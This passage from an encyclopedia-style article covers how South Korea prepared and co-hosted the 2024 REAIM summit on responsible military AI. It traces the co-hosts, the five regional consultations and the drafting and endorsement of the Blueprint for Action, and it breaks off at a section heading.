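# How South Korea prepared and co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI

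## The organisers and the co-hosts

The Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international conferences on how armed forces develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The Hague hosted the first summit in February 2023, Seoul the second on 9 and 10 September 2024, and the Spanish city of A Coruña the third in February 2026. South Korea ran the Seoul summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to foreign ministry figures in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report. Its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, was endorsed by 61 states. Endorsement expresses political support but creates no legal duty.

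### From The Hague to Seoul

REAIM began as a Dutch project. The 2023 summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). South Korea became involved through an accord that President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Mark Rutte signed in Seoul in November 2022. Kang (2023), in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*, reported that the two governments held the summit as one of the measures to implement the accord. The Dutch ambassador in Seoul, Joanne Doornewaard, described the summit as an example of how smaller and medium-sized countries can start an international discussion.

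About 2,000 people attended the summit. Its main result was the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), a non-binding text in which Courthouse News counted 25 points. The summit did not open treaty talks. The endorsing states recognise in the text's opening that AI can improve military decision-making but also carries risks, many of which they cannot yet foresee. They call on one another to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI, to share good practices and to develop national frameworks.

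Published counts of the endorsing states differ slightly. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), gave the number as more than 60 on the final day. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave it as 57 a month later. Courthouse News reported that another 20 states at the summit had not endorsed the text when the summit closed, which roughly fits the 80 government delegations in Kang's account. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the text, and Russia was not invited to the summit. Brazil, India and South Africa did not endorse it. In a later article, Just Security attributed this to their caution about building norms outside the United Nations, and noted that the three supported the summit itself.

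At the closing ceremony of the first summit, Park Jin, then South Korea's foreign minister, announced that his country would host the next one "in cooperation with the Netherlands". He cited its experience with the Nuclear Security Summit of 2012 and a cyberspace conference in 2013. Hoekstra thanked South Korea in the closing speech and promised full Dutch support. The Netherlands also ran its own project alongside the summits, a body of experts called the Global Commission on REAIM. *Second GC REAIM meeting* (2024), by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes the commission, for which the centre acts as secretariat.

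### Two neighbouring forums

Governments were already discussing part of this subject in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The group discusses, broadly, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It has met yearly since 2016 and decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a result. Just Security described the group's progress as incremental. France and Germany had come to support prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, but several major military states, including South Korea and the United Kingdom, still opposed any new legally binding instrument.

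REAIM covers a wider subject than the GGE and has looser rules. Its topics include software that supports commanders' decisions, AI in connection with nuclear weapons, and changes in how armed forces are organised, none of which has to involve an autonomous weapon. Companies and academics join the discussion. The outcome document does not require consensus, because each state chooses whether to endorse it. This lets a summit produce a document in two days, while the GGE has gone years without an instrument, but it is also why the document is not binding.

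The other forum is easier to confuse with REAIM because it met in the same city in the same year. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a civilian event, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and focused on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. In a speech the week before REAIM, which Publicnow (2024) carried, the South Korean foreign ministry said that the May summit had dealt with AI governance "in the non-military domain" and that the September summit would deal with the military domain.

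### How the South Korean government divided the work

The foreign ministry took the lead and created a Preparatory Team for the summit, headed by Ambassador Lee Won Ik. The Ministry of National Defense was joint organiser. Foreign ministry releases use "co-hosts" both for these two ministries and for the partner states, sometimes in the same text.

On 3 June 2024, about 100 days before the summit, Lee chaired an interagency meeting to review preparations. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), the participants besides the two ministries included the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, the Agency for Defense Development (which develops weapons for the state), the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission, which oversees data protection, is the only civilian regulator on the ministry's list, and the ministry did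 not explain why the commission attended.

The participants' agreement was mostly about scheduling. Two other defence meetings were due in Seoul that week, both under the defence ministry: a ministerial meeting of South Korea and the member states of the UN Command on 10 September, and the Seoul Defense Dialogue on 11 and 12 September. (The UN Command is the multinational force that supports South Korea's security.) The agencies agreed to cooperate so that the three events would reinforce one another. The ministry's summary doesn't include a budget or a list of tasks for each agency.

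The timing made the trip more worthwhile for defence ministers. The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, came for both REAIM and the UN Command meeting. A British minister, Lord Coaker, attended all three events, according to Asian Lite's *Boost for Indo-Pacific security cooperation as Coaker visits region* (2024). South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, held separate talks with the Dutch and Singaporean ministers on the first day, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024). Before the summit, Just Security expected more defence ministers than foreign ministers to attend, and took this as a sign that defence ministries were becoming alert to the subject. That may be right, but the timing of the events is a likely cause too.

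On 1 August, Lee's team briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the summit's tentative programme, logistics and planned results, then took questions. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024) that many ambassadors came despite the summer holidays. By then the ministry had chosen two hotels in central Seoul as the venues and opened registration to anyone interested in the subject.

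At the summit the two ministries divided the work in a similar way. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul gave the opening remarks and Kim the welcoming remarks. The next day Cho chaired the ministerial roundtable and Kim gave its keynote speech. The Agency for Defense Development, which had been at the June meeting, ran booths demonstrating robots that explore on their own.

### From three co-hosts to five

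The list of partner states changed during 2024, but the public record of the change is incomplete. Park's announcement in February 2023 mentioned only the Netherlands. Singapore first appears in that record a year later, as joint host of the Asian regional consultation on 26 and 27 February 2024, one of five preparatory meetings of governments. The foreign ministry named South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore as the summit's co-hosts in a release on 3 June.

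Two weeks later, the foreign ministry left Singapore out again, writing in a release of 17 June, distributed by Publicnow (2024), that "the Korean and Dutch governments" would co-host. On 1 August, the ministry's account of the briefing and the report by The Korea Times (2024) both listed all three countries. Singapore is very unlikely to have left in June and rejoined by August. The ministry's staff more probably reused older wording, so any single list is weak evidence of who was a co-host on a given day.

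Kenya and the United Kingdom were the last co-hosts to be named. On 29 August a South Korean diplomat in Nairobi discussed the summit, among other topics, with Patrick Mariru, the senior civil servant in Kenya's defence ministry. Makong, reporting the meeting on 30 August, named the Netherlands and Singapore as South Korea's co-hosts and wrote that the Kenyan ministry would "represent Kenya at the Summit". Nothing in the report suggests that Kenya had a role in hosting it. The earliest dated text that names all five countries is the Just Security article, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) lists under 6 September in *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* (2024). Singapore's defence ministry named the same five on 8 September in *Minister for Defence to Visit the Republic of Korea* (2024), and the organisers did so on the opening day, according to The Korea Times (2024).

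So the two states publicly became co-hosts between 1 August and 6 September, possibly in the last week. The shorter window depends on the Kenyan report being up to date, which is doubtful because old lists stayed in use for so long. A photo caption in the Korea Herald report of 10 September still listed only three co-hosts, although the article beneath it listed five. The two states may also have privately agreed to the role before any of these texts appeared.

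Neither South Korea nor the two new co-hosts appear to have published a date or a reason for the additions. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) thanked Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, "who join as co-hosts this year", but did not explain the choice. Kenya's hosting of the African consultation in June and the United Kingdom's partnership with South Korea for the civilian summit in May may help explain it. But hosting a consultation cannot have been the rule for selection, because Türkiye, Chile and Costa Rica also hosted one and did not become co-hosts of the summit. The United Kingdom did, without having held a meeting on its soil, since the consultation for Europe and North America took place online.

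It would have made sense to seek co-hosts from a wider range of regions. Just Security wrote days before the summit that many still saw REAIM as a mainly Western initiative, and including an African co-host was one possible response. This is also inference, as no official of the five governments is known to have given that reason.

### What each co-host did

The Netherlands did the most after South Korea. It organised the regional consultations jointly with Seoul, addressed the longer term through the Global Commission, and sent its defence minister, Brekelmans. *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that he spoke at the opening session on behalf of all the co-hosts.

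Singapore hosted the Asian consultation, which one of its research institutes, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), helped organise. The defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, led Singapore's delegation, and his ministry had announced beforehand that he would speak.

Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, also led her country's delegation. At the ministerial roundtable, Tuya said Kenya would be in the core group behind a UN resolution on military AI, with the Netherlands and South Korea. Tuya also committed Kenya to implementing the Blueprint for Action, according to KUTV's *REAIM Summit 2024 Calls for Global Cooperation on Responsible AI Governance* (2024). This was a substantial role for a state that had joined the list of co-hosts so late, and it suggests Kenya was involved earlier than the lists show.

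The British contribution is the least clear. The foreign ministry listed Paul Lincoln, a senior British defence ministry official, as head of the British delegation at the opening, which made the United Kingdom the only visiting co-host without a minister in that role. Coaker also attended the summit but may have arrived later. The United Kingdom has no documented task in the preparations beyond sending these two.

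How the five shared the costs is unknown. Slightly more is known about who drafted the Blueprint. Just Security reported that a group of 35 countries had negotiated and agreed the text before the summit, but did not say who wrote the first version or whether all the co-hosts took part. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a later account published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Afina credited South Korea with distilling the views from the regional consultations into the document. Kenya and the United Kingdom may well have been among the 35, but as co-hosts they probably had little time to change anything, because Lee's team was already briefing diplomats on the programme and expected results on 1 August.

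### Why South Korea wanted the summit

The Yoon government's stated motive was its "Global Pivotal State" foreign policy, under which South Korea would take a larger part in setting international rules. The foreign ministry cited the policy in the June release on the consultations and again in its summary of the event, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Cho also cited it in the opening speech. The ministry was more candid about national interest in the speech from the week before, when it talked of shaping the "rules of the game" in fields where Korea has a comparative advantage, and named AI and cyber security.

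The Dutch embassy made a similar case in *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (Netherlands and You, 2024), which lists South Korea's qualifications as host: it makes the memory chips that AI depends on, has its own generative AI models and builds defence equipment that uses AI. Korean companies held an exhibition in the lobby of one of the summit hotels, and the foreign ministry wrote afterwards that they had used it to promote their products to foreign visitors.

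"Global Pivotal State" would justify hosting almost any summit, including the civilian one in May, so it explains little about the choice of military AI. Park had given a more specific reason in The Hague in 2023, saying that the issue mattered especially to a country facing North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. A forum that produces non-binding documents also suits a government that has opposed a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the GGE, although South Korean ministers did not put it that way. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), granted that the summit would give states a platform to discuss putting their commitments into practice, but thought it "unlikely to deliver".

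### What became of the five

The most concrete plan for keeping the co-hosts together came from Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at RSIS in Singapore. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (January 2025), he argued that the Blueprint lacked guidance on implementation and had no institution behind it. He proposed working groups on particular issues, each under one of the five co-hosts, so that no single state would have to do all the coordination. States that had endorsed the Blueprint could fund the Global Commission to support the groups. Singapore would be well placed to lead in Southeast Asia, where only Brunei and the Philippines had also endorsed the Blueprint.

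The five governments did not take this up. When Harjani wrote, the third summit had no date or host. By May 2025 South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands were working as a smaller group, and they held a new Asia-Pacific consultation in Seoul, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). The three governments convened all five consultations that year, according to Afina. Kenya remained involved as host of the African one, and France and Pakistan helped with two others.

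Spain then organised the summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. As in Seoul, the foreign and defence ministries shared the work, this time with the city council. Spain coordinated with the Netherlands and South Korea, according to *Spain will host an international summit* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom no longer appear among the organisers, and again no government seems to have explained the change. All three still supported REAIM, since the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists them as endorsing states.

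The working groups were still only a proposal in July 2026. Harjani (2026) recommended them again in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, this time without assigning them to the Seoul co-hosts. In a discouraging precedent, states that had endorsed a separate US declaration on military AI formed three such groups in 2024, but the work stopped after the administration changed in Washington at the start of 2025.

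Kenya, one of the three states that joined South Korea and the Netherlands as co-hosts in 2024, will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In its announcement, *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026), Kenya's Ministry of Defence cited the co-hosting in Seoul and the two African consultations in Nairobi as evidence of the country's growing role. By October 2026, Kenya was stepping up its preparations for the summit.

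## The five regional consultations

Between February and June 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations with governments on military AI. In a release after the last one (Publicnow, 2024), the South Korean foreign ministry said the consultations were meant to improve understanding of the subject in each region before the summit. It promised to use the opinions it had gathered in its preparations.

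| Place and region | Dates in 2024 | Regional host | Partner institution | Participating states, besides South Korea and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Asia | 26–27 February | Singapore | RSIS | 13: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Istanbul: South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | 22–23 May | Türkiye | National Defence University of Türkiye | No public list found |
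| Online: Europe and North America | 30 May | None | None named | No public list found |
| Nairobi: Africa | 5–6 June | Kenya | Kenya Defence Forces and National Defence University–Kenya | 13: Burundi, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda |
| Santiago: Latin America and the Caribbean | 13–14 June | Chile and Costa Rica | Law faculty of the University of Chile | 14: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |

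The hosts and partners in the table come from Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, UNIDIR's 2024 report on the consultations. The lists of states have small inconsistencies. Mwende's *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (2024) gives a total of 14 countries for Nairobi, but it names 13 including Kenya, or 15 when the two conveners are added. For Santiago, *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaves out Peru, which the South Korean ministry had included.

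Sources also give different lengths for the same meeting. For example, Afina dates the Singapore consultation to 27 February, while the South Korean ministry gives 26 and 27 February. Both are correct, because each of the four in-person consultations came the day after a one-day forecasting exercise and the ministry counted both days. The online meeting had no exercise.

### How the meetings worked

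The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation known mainly for mediating in armed conflicts, ran the forecasting exercise. Officials and some observers worked through scenarios in which a government has to make a decision about AI. One was about buying foreign AI systems for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Another dealt with military decisions made under high tension and time pressure. A third involved police decision-support software trained on public databases and synthetic (artificially generated) data. For each scenario, participants considered the policy problems and the practical responses open to a government.

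The consultation itself took place on the second day. Experts framed the discussion, and officials presented their countries' policies and priorities. The experts came from the UN's disarmament office, universities, regional bodies and research institutes such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Afina's list of attending organisations, which may be incomplete, includes no companies.

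The organisers framed the exchange with questions on six subjects:

- the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly
- what helps or hinders cooperation, within the region and internationally
- the region's views on applying international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict, to military AI
- how states put responsible AI into practice, and which good practices they could share
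- priorities for international discussion
- next steps for the governance of military AI

The consultations collected governments' views through these questions, none of which was about a draft of the summit's outcome document. The wording of that document was negotiated in a separate step.

### Singapore as an example

Singapore's defence ministry hosted the first consultation. The Military Transformations Programme at RSIS organised it with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). Twelve invited states, besides the three conveners (South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore), sent officials from their foreign and defence ministries. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed China, India and Pakistan among them in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), so three nuclear-armed states with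 tense relations attended the same meeting.

Youn Jong Kwon, the South Korean ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs, opened the meeting by calling for norms that balance the benefits and risks of military AI. In his keynote address, Brigadier-General Frederick Choo of Singapore's defence ministry made a similar point and added that governance would require cooperation within countries as well as between them.

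The discussion that followed focused on regional concerns, above all maritime security, which was contentious. Asian states wanted AI to help them watch their sea borders, and were interested in autonomous functions because communication links often fail on the high seas. They also insisted on thorough acceptance tests for systems bought abroad, which may not have been designed for local waters. Many participants thought the implications for maritime law needed more study. Some wanted to ban certain uses, such as highly destructive ones, because of their humanitarian impact, while others preferred to judge case by case.

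India attended the consultation in Singapore, South Africa the one in Nairobi, and Brazil the one in Santiago, although none of the three had endorsed the Call to Action. It was easy for such states to take part because they did not have to endorse anything at the end.

Attending a consultation did not reliably lead to later support. Of the five Southeast Asian states invited to the Singapore consultation, only the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint for Action by January 2025.

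### What the regions had in common

Afina identified six points on which states in most or all regions converged: the opportunities that responsible AI offers, compliance with international law and ethics, the human element in accountability, engagement with companies and other stakeholders, dialogue within regions, and capacity-building. Capacity-building covers training, expertise and other help for states with few resources of their own.

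States in every region saw uses for AI in intelligence, logistics, planning and personnel management. Some African navies already used AI-enabled surveillance against pirates. The participants had no agreed definition of "responsible", so Afina could only list elements they associated with it, such as human involvement, accountability and risk management.

Almost all states considered compliance with international law essential, but they emphasised different parts of it. States in most regions focused on humanitarian law. Latin American and Caribbean states gave more attention to human rights law, which also applies outside armed conflict, and African states stressed the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. At the Istanbul meeting, states worried about how to hold armed groups to account. They also worried about who is liable when an opaque system malfunctions, and whether the company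 that built it could be responsible.

States generally wanted human judgment or oversight to remain part of military decisions. Some argued that a human cannot always be in the loop, for instance when software defends a network against a cyberattack. Commanders would still be responsible for the operation.

Governments disagreed about the role of companies, both within and between regions. Some thought only states should make norms, with companies and civil society helping to put them into practice afterwards. Others wanted industry and civil society to contribute to the formal deliberations. Some Asian and Latin American states also wanted companies to know more about the law, because developers who build systems for a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets.

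African states pressed hardest for regional dialogue. They wanted a common position for the continent, and many were waiting for the African Union's Continental AI Strategy before completing their own policies. The Union adopted the strategy on 17 June, eleven days after the Nairobi consultation. Some NATO members were interested in a regulator within the alliance that could enforce legal and ethical requirements and investigate incidents. Latin American and Caribbean states praised the cyber training they had received from the Organization of American States and wanted it extended to AI.

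Afina described these as points of "nuanced convergence", which is fair but generous. Governments agreed that law, human responsibility and industry matter, but they had not settled which law to emphasise, how much human control to require or whether companies should take part in the discussions.

### Where they differed

The five points of divergence were local circumstances, legal and regulatory traditions, the ranking of risks, resources, and what Afina called the "desired endgame", meaning the result states want from international talks.

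Risk priorities also varied within regions. In Asia, some states were most concerned about misuse and the spread of AI to "malicious" actors, and others about humanitarian harm. Some raised nuclear issues and strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first. Some African states put the integration of AI into nuclear command and control first, while others saw it as less relevant to their region. Latin American and Caribbean states emphasised the danger that armed groups would acquire AI and use it for organised crime. They were also concerned about the effects on human rights and development.

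Armed groups came up at all the consultations, but concerns about them differed by region. African states, whose continent has more than 30 armed conflicts involving such groups, focused on human rights and the wider effects on society and trade. In Istanbul, the main difficulty was enforcement, since investigators may be unable to reach a conflict area or collect evidence there. Latin American governments saw armed groups largely as a policing problem.

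States also differ in resources. Some have teams that work only on AI, but many armed forces give the subject to staff who also cover other new technologies. Only some states can pay for training centres.

States found it hardest to agree on what the talks should lead to. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others thought existing law was sufficient. They also disagreed about whether to hold the discussion inside the United Nations or in a more flexible forum outside it, such as REAIM.

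The regions differed on what form regulation should take. African states tended to prioritise a regional instrument and wanted international rules kept general. States at the Istanbul meeting wanted some formal framework, possibly a code of conduct. In Latin America, Brazil, Chile and Mexico focused on legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica favoured a political process that would set norms. Other states in the region supported regulation but feared that prohibitions would hinder them in fighting armed groups that were using AI. Europe and North America were split between binding rules inspired by the European Union's AI Act and voluntary ones.

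Afina argued that most of these differences were harmless, and sometimes desirable, as long as states coordinated and understood one another's reasons. This is convincing for local priorities, since an Asian government can work on safety at sea while an African one works on armed groups. It is less convincing for disagreements about the eventual outcome, because some European and North American participants did not want even a document that might lead to a treaty. Better understanding would not have reconciled them with governments that wanted a treaty.

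### Why Santiago also covered policing and border security

The Santiago meeting covered a wider subject than the others. Chile's foreign ministry called it a workshop on AI in the military domain "y de seguridad en general" (and in security generally), which included law enforcement, border security and the fight against transnational organised crime.

Afina attributed the change to the region's security situation. Governments there are less concerned with wars between states than with organised crime, and Costa Rica, one of the two regional hosts, has no army. A discussion confined to military uses would therefore have missed many of the systems these governments expected to use. Smaller states also saw AI surveillance and cyber defence as a way to make up for staff shortages.

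The wider scope brought up a problem that might not have arisen under a purely military agenda. Small Caribbean states have consented to larger states intervening against crime on their territory, and those operations often use AI in ways that the consenting government cannot see. Afina thinks transparency standards for such operations would help. The discussion also showed that the term "military domain" is unclear. Fighting organised crime is a military task in some regions and a police task in others, so whether an international document covers an AI system could depend on where a state uses it.

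### How reliable the record is

Almost everything publicly known about what governments said at the consultations comes from Afina's report. Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, attended all five meetings, but the report contains the institute's reflections, not minutes. It usually attributes views to "some" or "a number of" states in a region, so a reader cannot tell whether two governments held a view or ten, or whether the Chinese delegation in Singapore said anything about nuclear stability. The passage on Latin America is a rare exception, naming Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica.

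South Korea and the Netherlands, which convened the meetings, and the United Kingdom are among the eight governments that fund the UNIDIR programme behind the report. Microsoft also contributes. UNIDIR (2026) has since described itself as an adviser to the summits' successive host states, including South Korea. These ties are a reason for caution about the report's favourable judgments, such as its conclusion that the consultations were "useful to ensure inclusivity". They do not make its account of the disagreements suspect, since Afina reported them at length and the conveners had no obvious interest in exaggerating them.

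Harjani reached a similar conclusion in a January 2025 commentary for RSIS. He thought inclusiveness was perhaps the most important feature of the consultations, because they gave smaller and less economically developed countries a voice and a chance to reflect on their positions. He suggested making the consultations permanent and involving regional organisations in carrying out the Blueprint. He argued that many governments would rather pay for work in their own region than for a global body over which they have less influence. He acknowledged that this would be hard in Southeast Asia, where ASEAN, the regional organisation, prefers not to interfere in its members' affairs. RSIS had helped organise the Singapore meeting, so this too is an insider's assessment.

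The lists of participants partly support the praise. Burundi, Jamaica and El Salvador were able to discuss military AI, which they could rarely do elsewhere. But the 13 African participants were about a quarter of the continent's states, and fewer than half of the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean came to Santiago. The list for Singapore did not include Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or any Pacific island state. It is unclear whether the organisers invited other governments that declined.

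### The 2025 round

The round before the summit in A Coruña also had five meetings: in Seoul on 20 and 21 May 2025, in Geneva and online on 5 June (with France), in Islamabad on 17 and 18 June (with Pakistan), in Nairobi on 27 and 28 August (with Kenya), and in New York and online on 8 and 9 December. At the time of the Seoul meeting, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still expected the summit in September. The New York consultation, which was for Latin America and the Caribbean, would then have taken place three months after the summit.

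The organisers again divided the consultations by region but redrew the regions. Islamabad hosted the meeting for West Asia and the Middle East, and no group directly replaced the broad one that had met in Istanbul. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation moved out of the region but again covered policing and border security. Attendance changed little where figures exist. Officials from 12 countries came to Seoul, and delegates from 17 to Nairobi, according to ADF Magazine's *Kenya Calls for AI That Enhances Collective Security* (2026).

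UNIDIR had a much larger role in the 2025 round. It designed and ran the consultations, and replaced the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's forecasting exercise with its own tabletop exercise. Afina, who also wrote the report on this round, explained that participants followed a fictional scenario through the purchase of AI systems, their use and the response to an incident. They prioritized the assurances a buyer should require for three kinds of system: electronic warfare equipment, swarms of uncrewed vehicles for reconnaissance, and decision-support software. UNIDIR published the results by region, which provided some quantitative data of a kind missing from the 2024 report.

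Companies, academics and civil society groups also had a clearer role. They could join the tabletop exercise. UNIDIR also held a one-day round table for them after every consultation except the one in Geneva, where parts of the programme were open to them instead.

The questions for governments were also more practical. Officials described their national policies, explained why they had or had not endorsed the earlier summit documents, and said what they wanted from the next one. States reported progress on national strategies and asked for help putting principles into practice. Some concerns had become sharper. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply worried about AI and nuclear weapons, while African states concentrated on armed groups. Several governments, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity" of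 responsible AI. Many states said they preferred to hold talks between governments at the United Nations.

UNIDIR's larger role makes its independence a more pressing question than in 2024, because the institute was now reporting on meetings it had designed, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study.

Each round of consultations prepared for a particular summit, and the consultations have not become permanent in the way Harjani proposed. In July 2026, Harjani recommended expanding them to provide capacity-building for a larger group of states, an idea that had also come up at the 2025 meetings.

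## The agenda and the outcome document

The summit had a simpler agenda than the consultations. The Preparatory Team presented three themes to diplomats in Seoul on 1 August 2024, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Each theme had its own plenary panel and breakout sessions and became a part of the Blueprint for Action. In the opening speech, Foreign Minister Cho gave the themes shorter names, the "three A's".

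| Theme and plenary panel | Cho's term | Part of the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the implications of AI for international peace and security | Assessment | Clauses 1–6 |
| Implementing the responsible application of AI in the military domain | Application | Clauses 7–12 |
| Envisioning the future governance of AI in the military domain | Anchoring governance | Clauses 13–20 |

The first panel discussed how AI might affect conflicts and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Cho wanted this assessment to lead to "minimum guardrails", such as a rule that AI must not contribute to the spread of these weapons. The second panel looked for ways to turn general principles into measures. Cho's examples were legal reviews, safeguards against misuse, and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. The third panel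 discussed international cooperation, but neither Cho's speech nor the ministry's summary of the panel mentions a treaty.

### The programme

The panels and 47 breakout sessions ran over two days. Cho thanked 62 organisations for contributing to the breakout sessions.

Two special sessions, called REAIM Talks, covered the technology. In the first, experts from industry and universities explained what policymakers should understand about AI. In the second, technical experts discussed engineering methods for implementing responsible AI policies.

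Governments met separately on 10 September for a luncheon and then the ministerial roundtable. Representatives of more than 90 states presented their national priorities and concerns and discussed prospects for cooperation, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The summit drew 38 officials of ministerial rank, close to the 40 or so that Just Security had expected. Daum reported that Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told the roundtable that AI could lower the threshold for violence, but that "not deploying an AI system can also come at high costs" for armed forces.

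The industry exhibition and the youth sessions were side events. Denise Garcia, a political scientist and member of the Global Commission on REAIM, said that civil society attended "en masse" and that a large youth delegation came (Northeastern University, *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*, 2024). The ministry's published attendance figures do not divide participants by sector, so it is hard to compare civil society's turnout with industry's.

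### What the Blueprint contains

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is a short text addressed to companies, academics and civil society as well as states. The clauses on peace and security list benefits of military AI, such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control agreements. They also list risks, including biased data, an arms race and escalation. Five uses may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

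The second part contains the principles. Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. Human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force, has to be "appropriate", a word the text does not define. Military personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. The text also encourages legal reviews and mentions testing, training and national oversight as subjects for further discussion. The third part is mostly about continuing the talks, but also covers capacity-building and how states collect, store and share data.

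Brekelmans told Reuters that "now we are getting more towards action", as Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. According to the article, this included setting out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could take confidence-building measures, which are steps such as sharing information to reduce mistrust. But the outcome document contains no method for assessing risk, and it encourages states to develop confidence-building measures without describing any. Only three of its 20 clauses begin with "commit", and in these the endorsing states commit to more discussion, closer cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue.

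The Blueprint encourages legal reviews. Parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But Harjani pointed out in a January 2025 commentary for RSIS that few countries have the capacity to do this, and that general-purpose software is much harder to assess than a missile. The Blueprint does not explain how states that lack the lawyers and engineers for such reviews could obtain them.

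### Who drafted it and who endorsed it

Just Security reported that China was among the 35 countries that had agreed on the text before the summit. The article gives no source for this, and no other published account appears to confirm it.

On 10 September, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. The claim that China had agreed to the text rests on one sentence in a Just Security article. Chinese diplomats may have accepted the wording in the negotiations before their government declined to endorse it, or Just Security may have mistaken participation for agreement. China plausibly did participate, since it had endorsed the Call to Action and attended the consultation in Singapore.

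A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no reason for the decision and said that China would "remain open and constructive" (Klare and Liang, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, 2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggested that China did not want limits on its military competition with the United States and preferred frameworks led by the United Nations. The clause on nuclear weapons is a less likely reason, because two months later the Chinese and US leaders agreed publicly that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using such weapons.

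People outside government also contributed to the draft. Garcia described having "a very active role" in shaping its direction. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), the minister credited the document to the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society. Garcia's account supports this for academia. But if the text was already final, the panels and breakout sessions in Seoul came too late to change it.

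About 30 governments that sent representatives did not endorse the Blueprint. According to Just Security, the organisers had hoped to persuade Brazil, India and South Africa, which had not joined the Call to Action. India and Israel attended but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. It is unclear whether Brazil and South Africa endorsed it. The foreign ministry named some of the endorsing states to the press, including the United States, Japan, France, Pakistan and Ukraine, but a full official list is no longer easy to find.

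Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, defended the modest content. He told Lee that the Blueprint was "an incremental step forward" and that moving too fast would put many countries off. His defence is reasonable, although a third of the governments present found even this text too much or thought the summit was the wrong forum for it.

### How the text compares with the consultations

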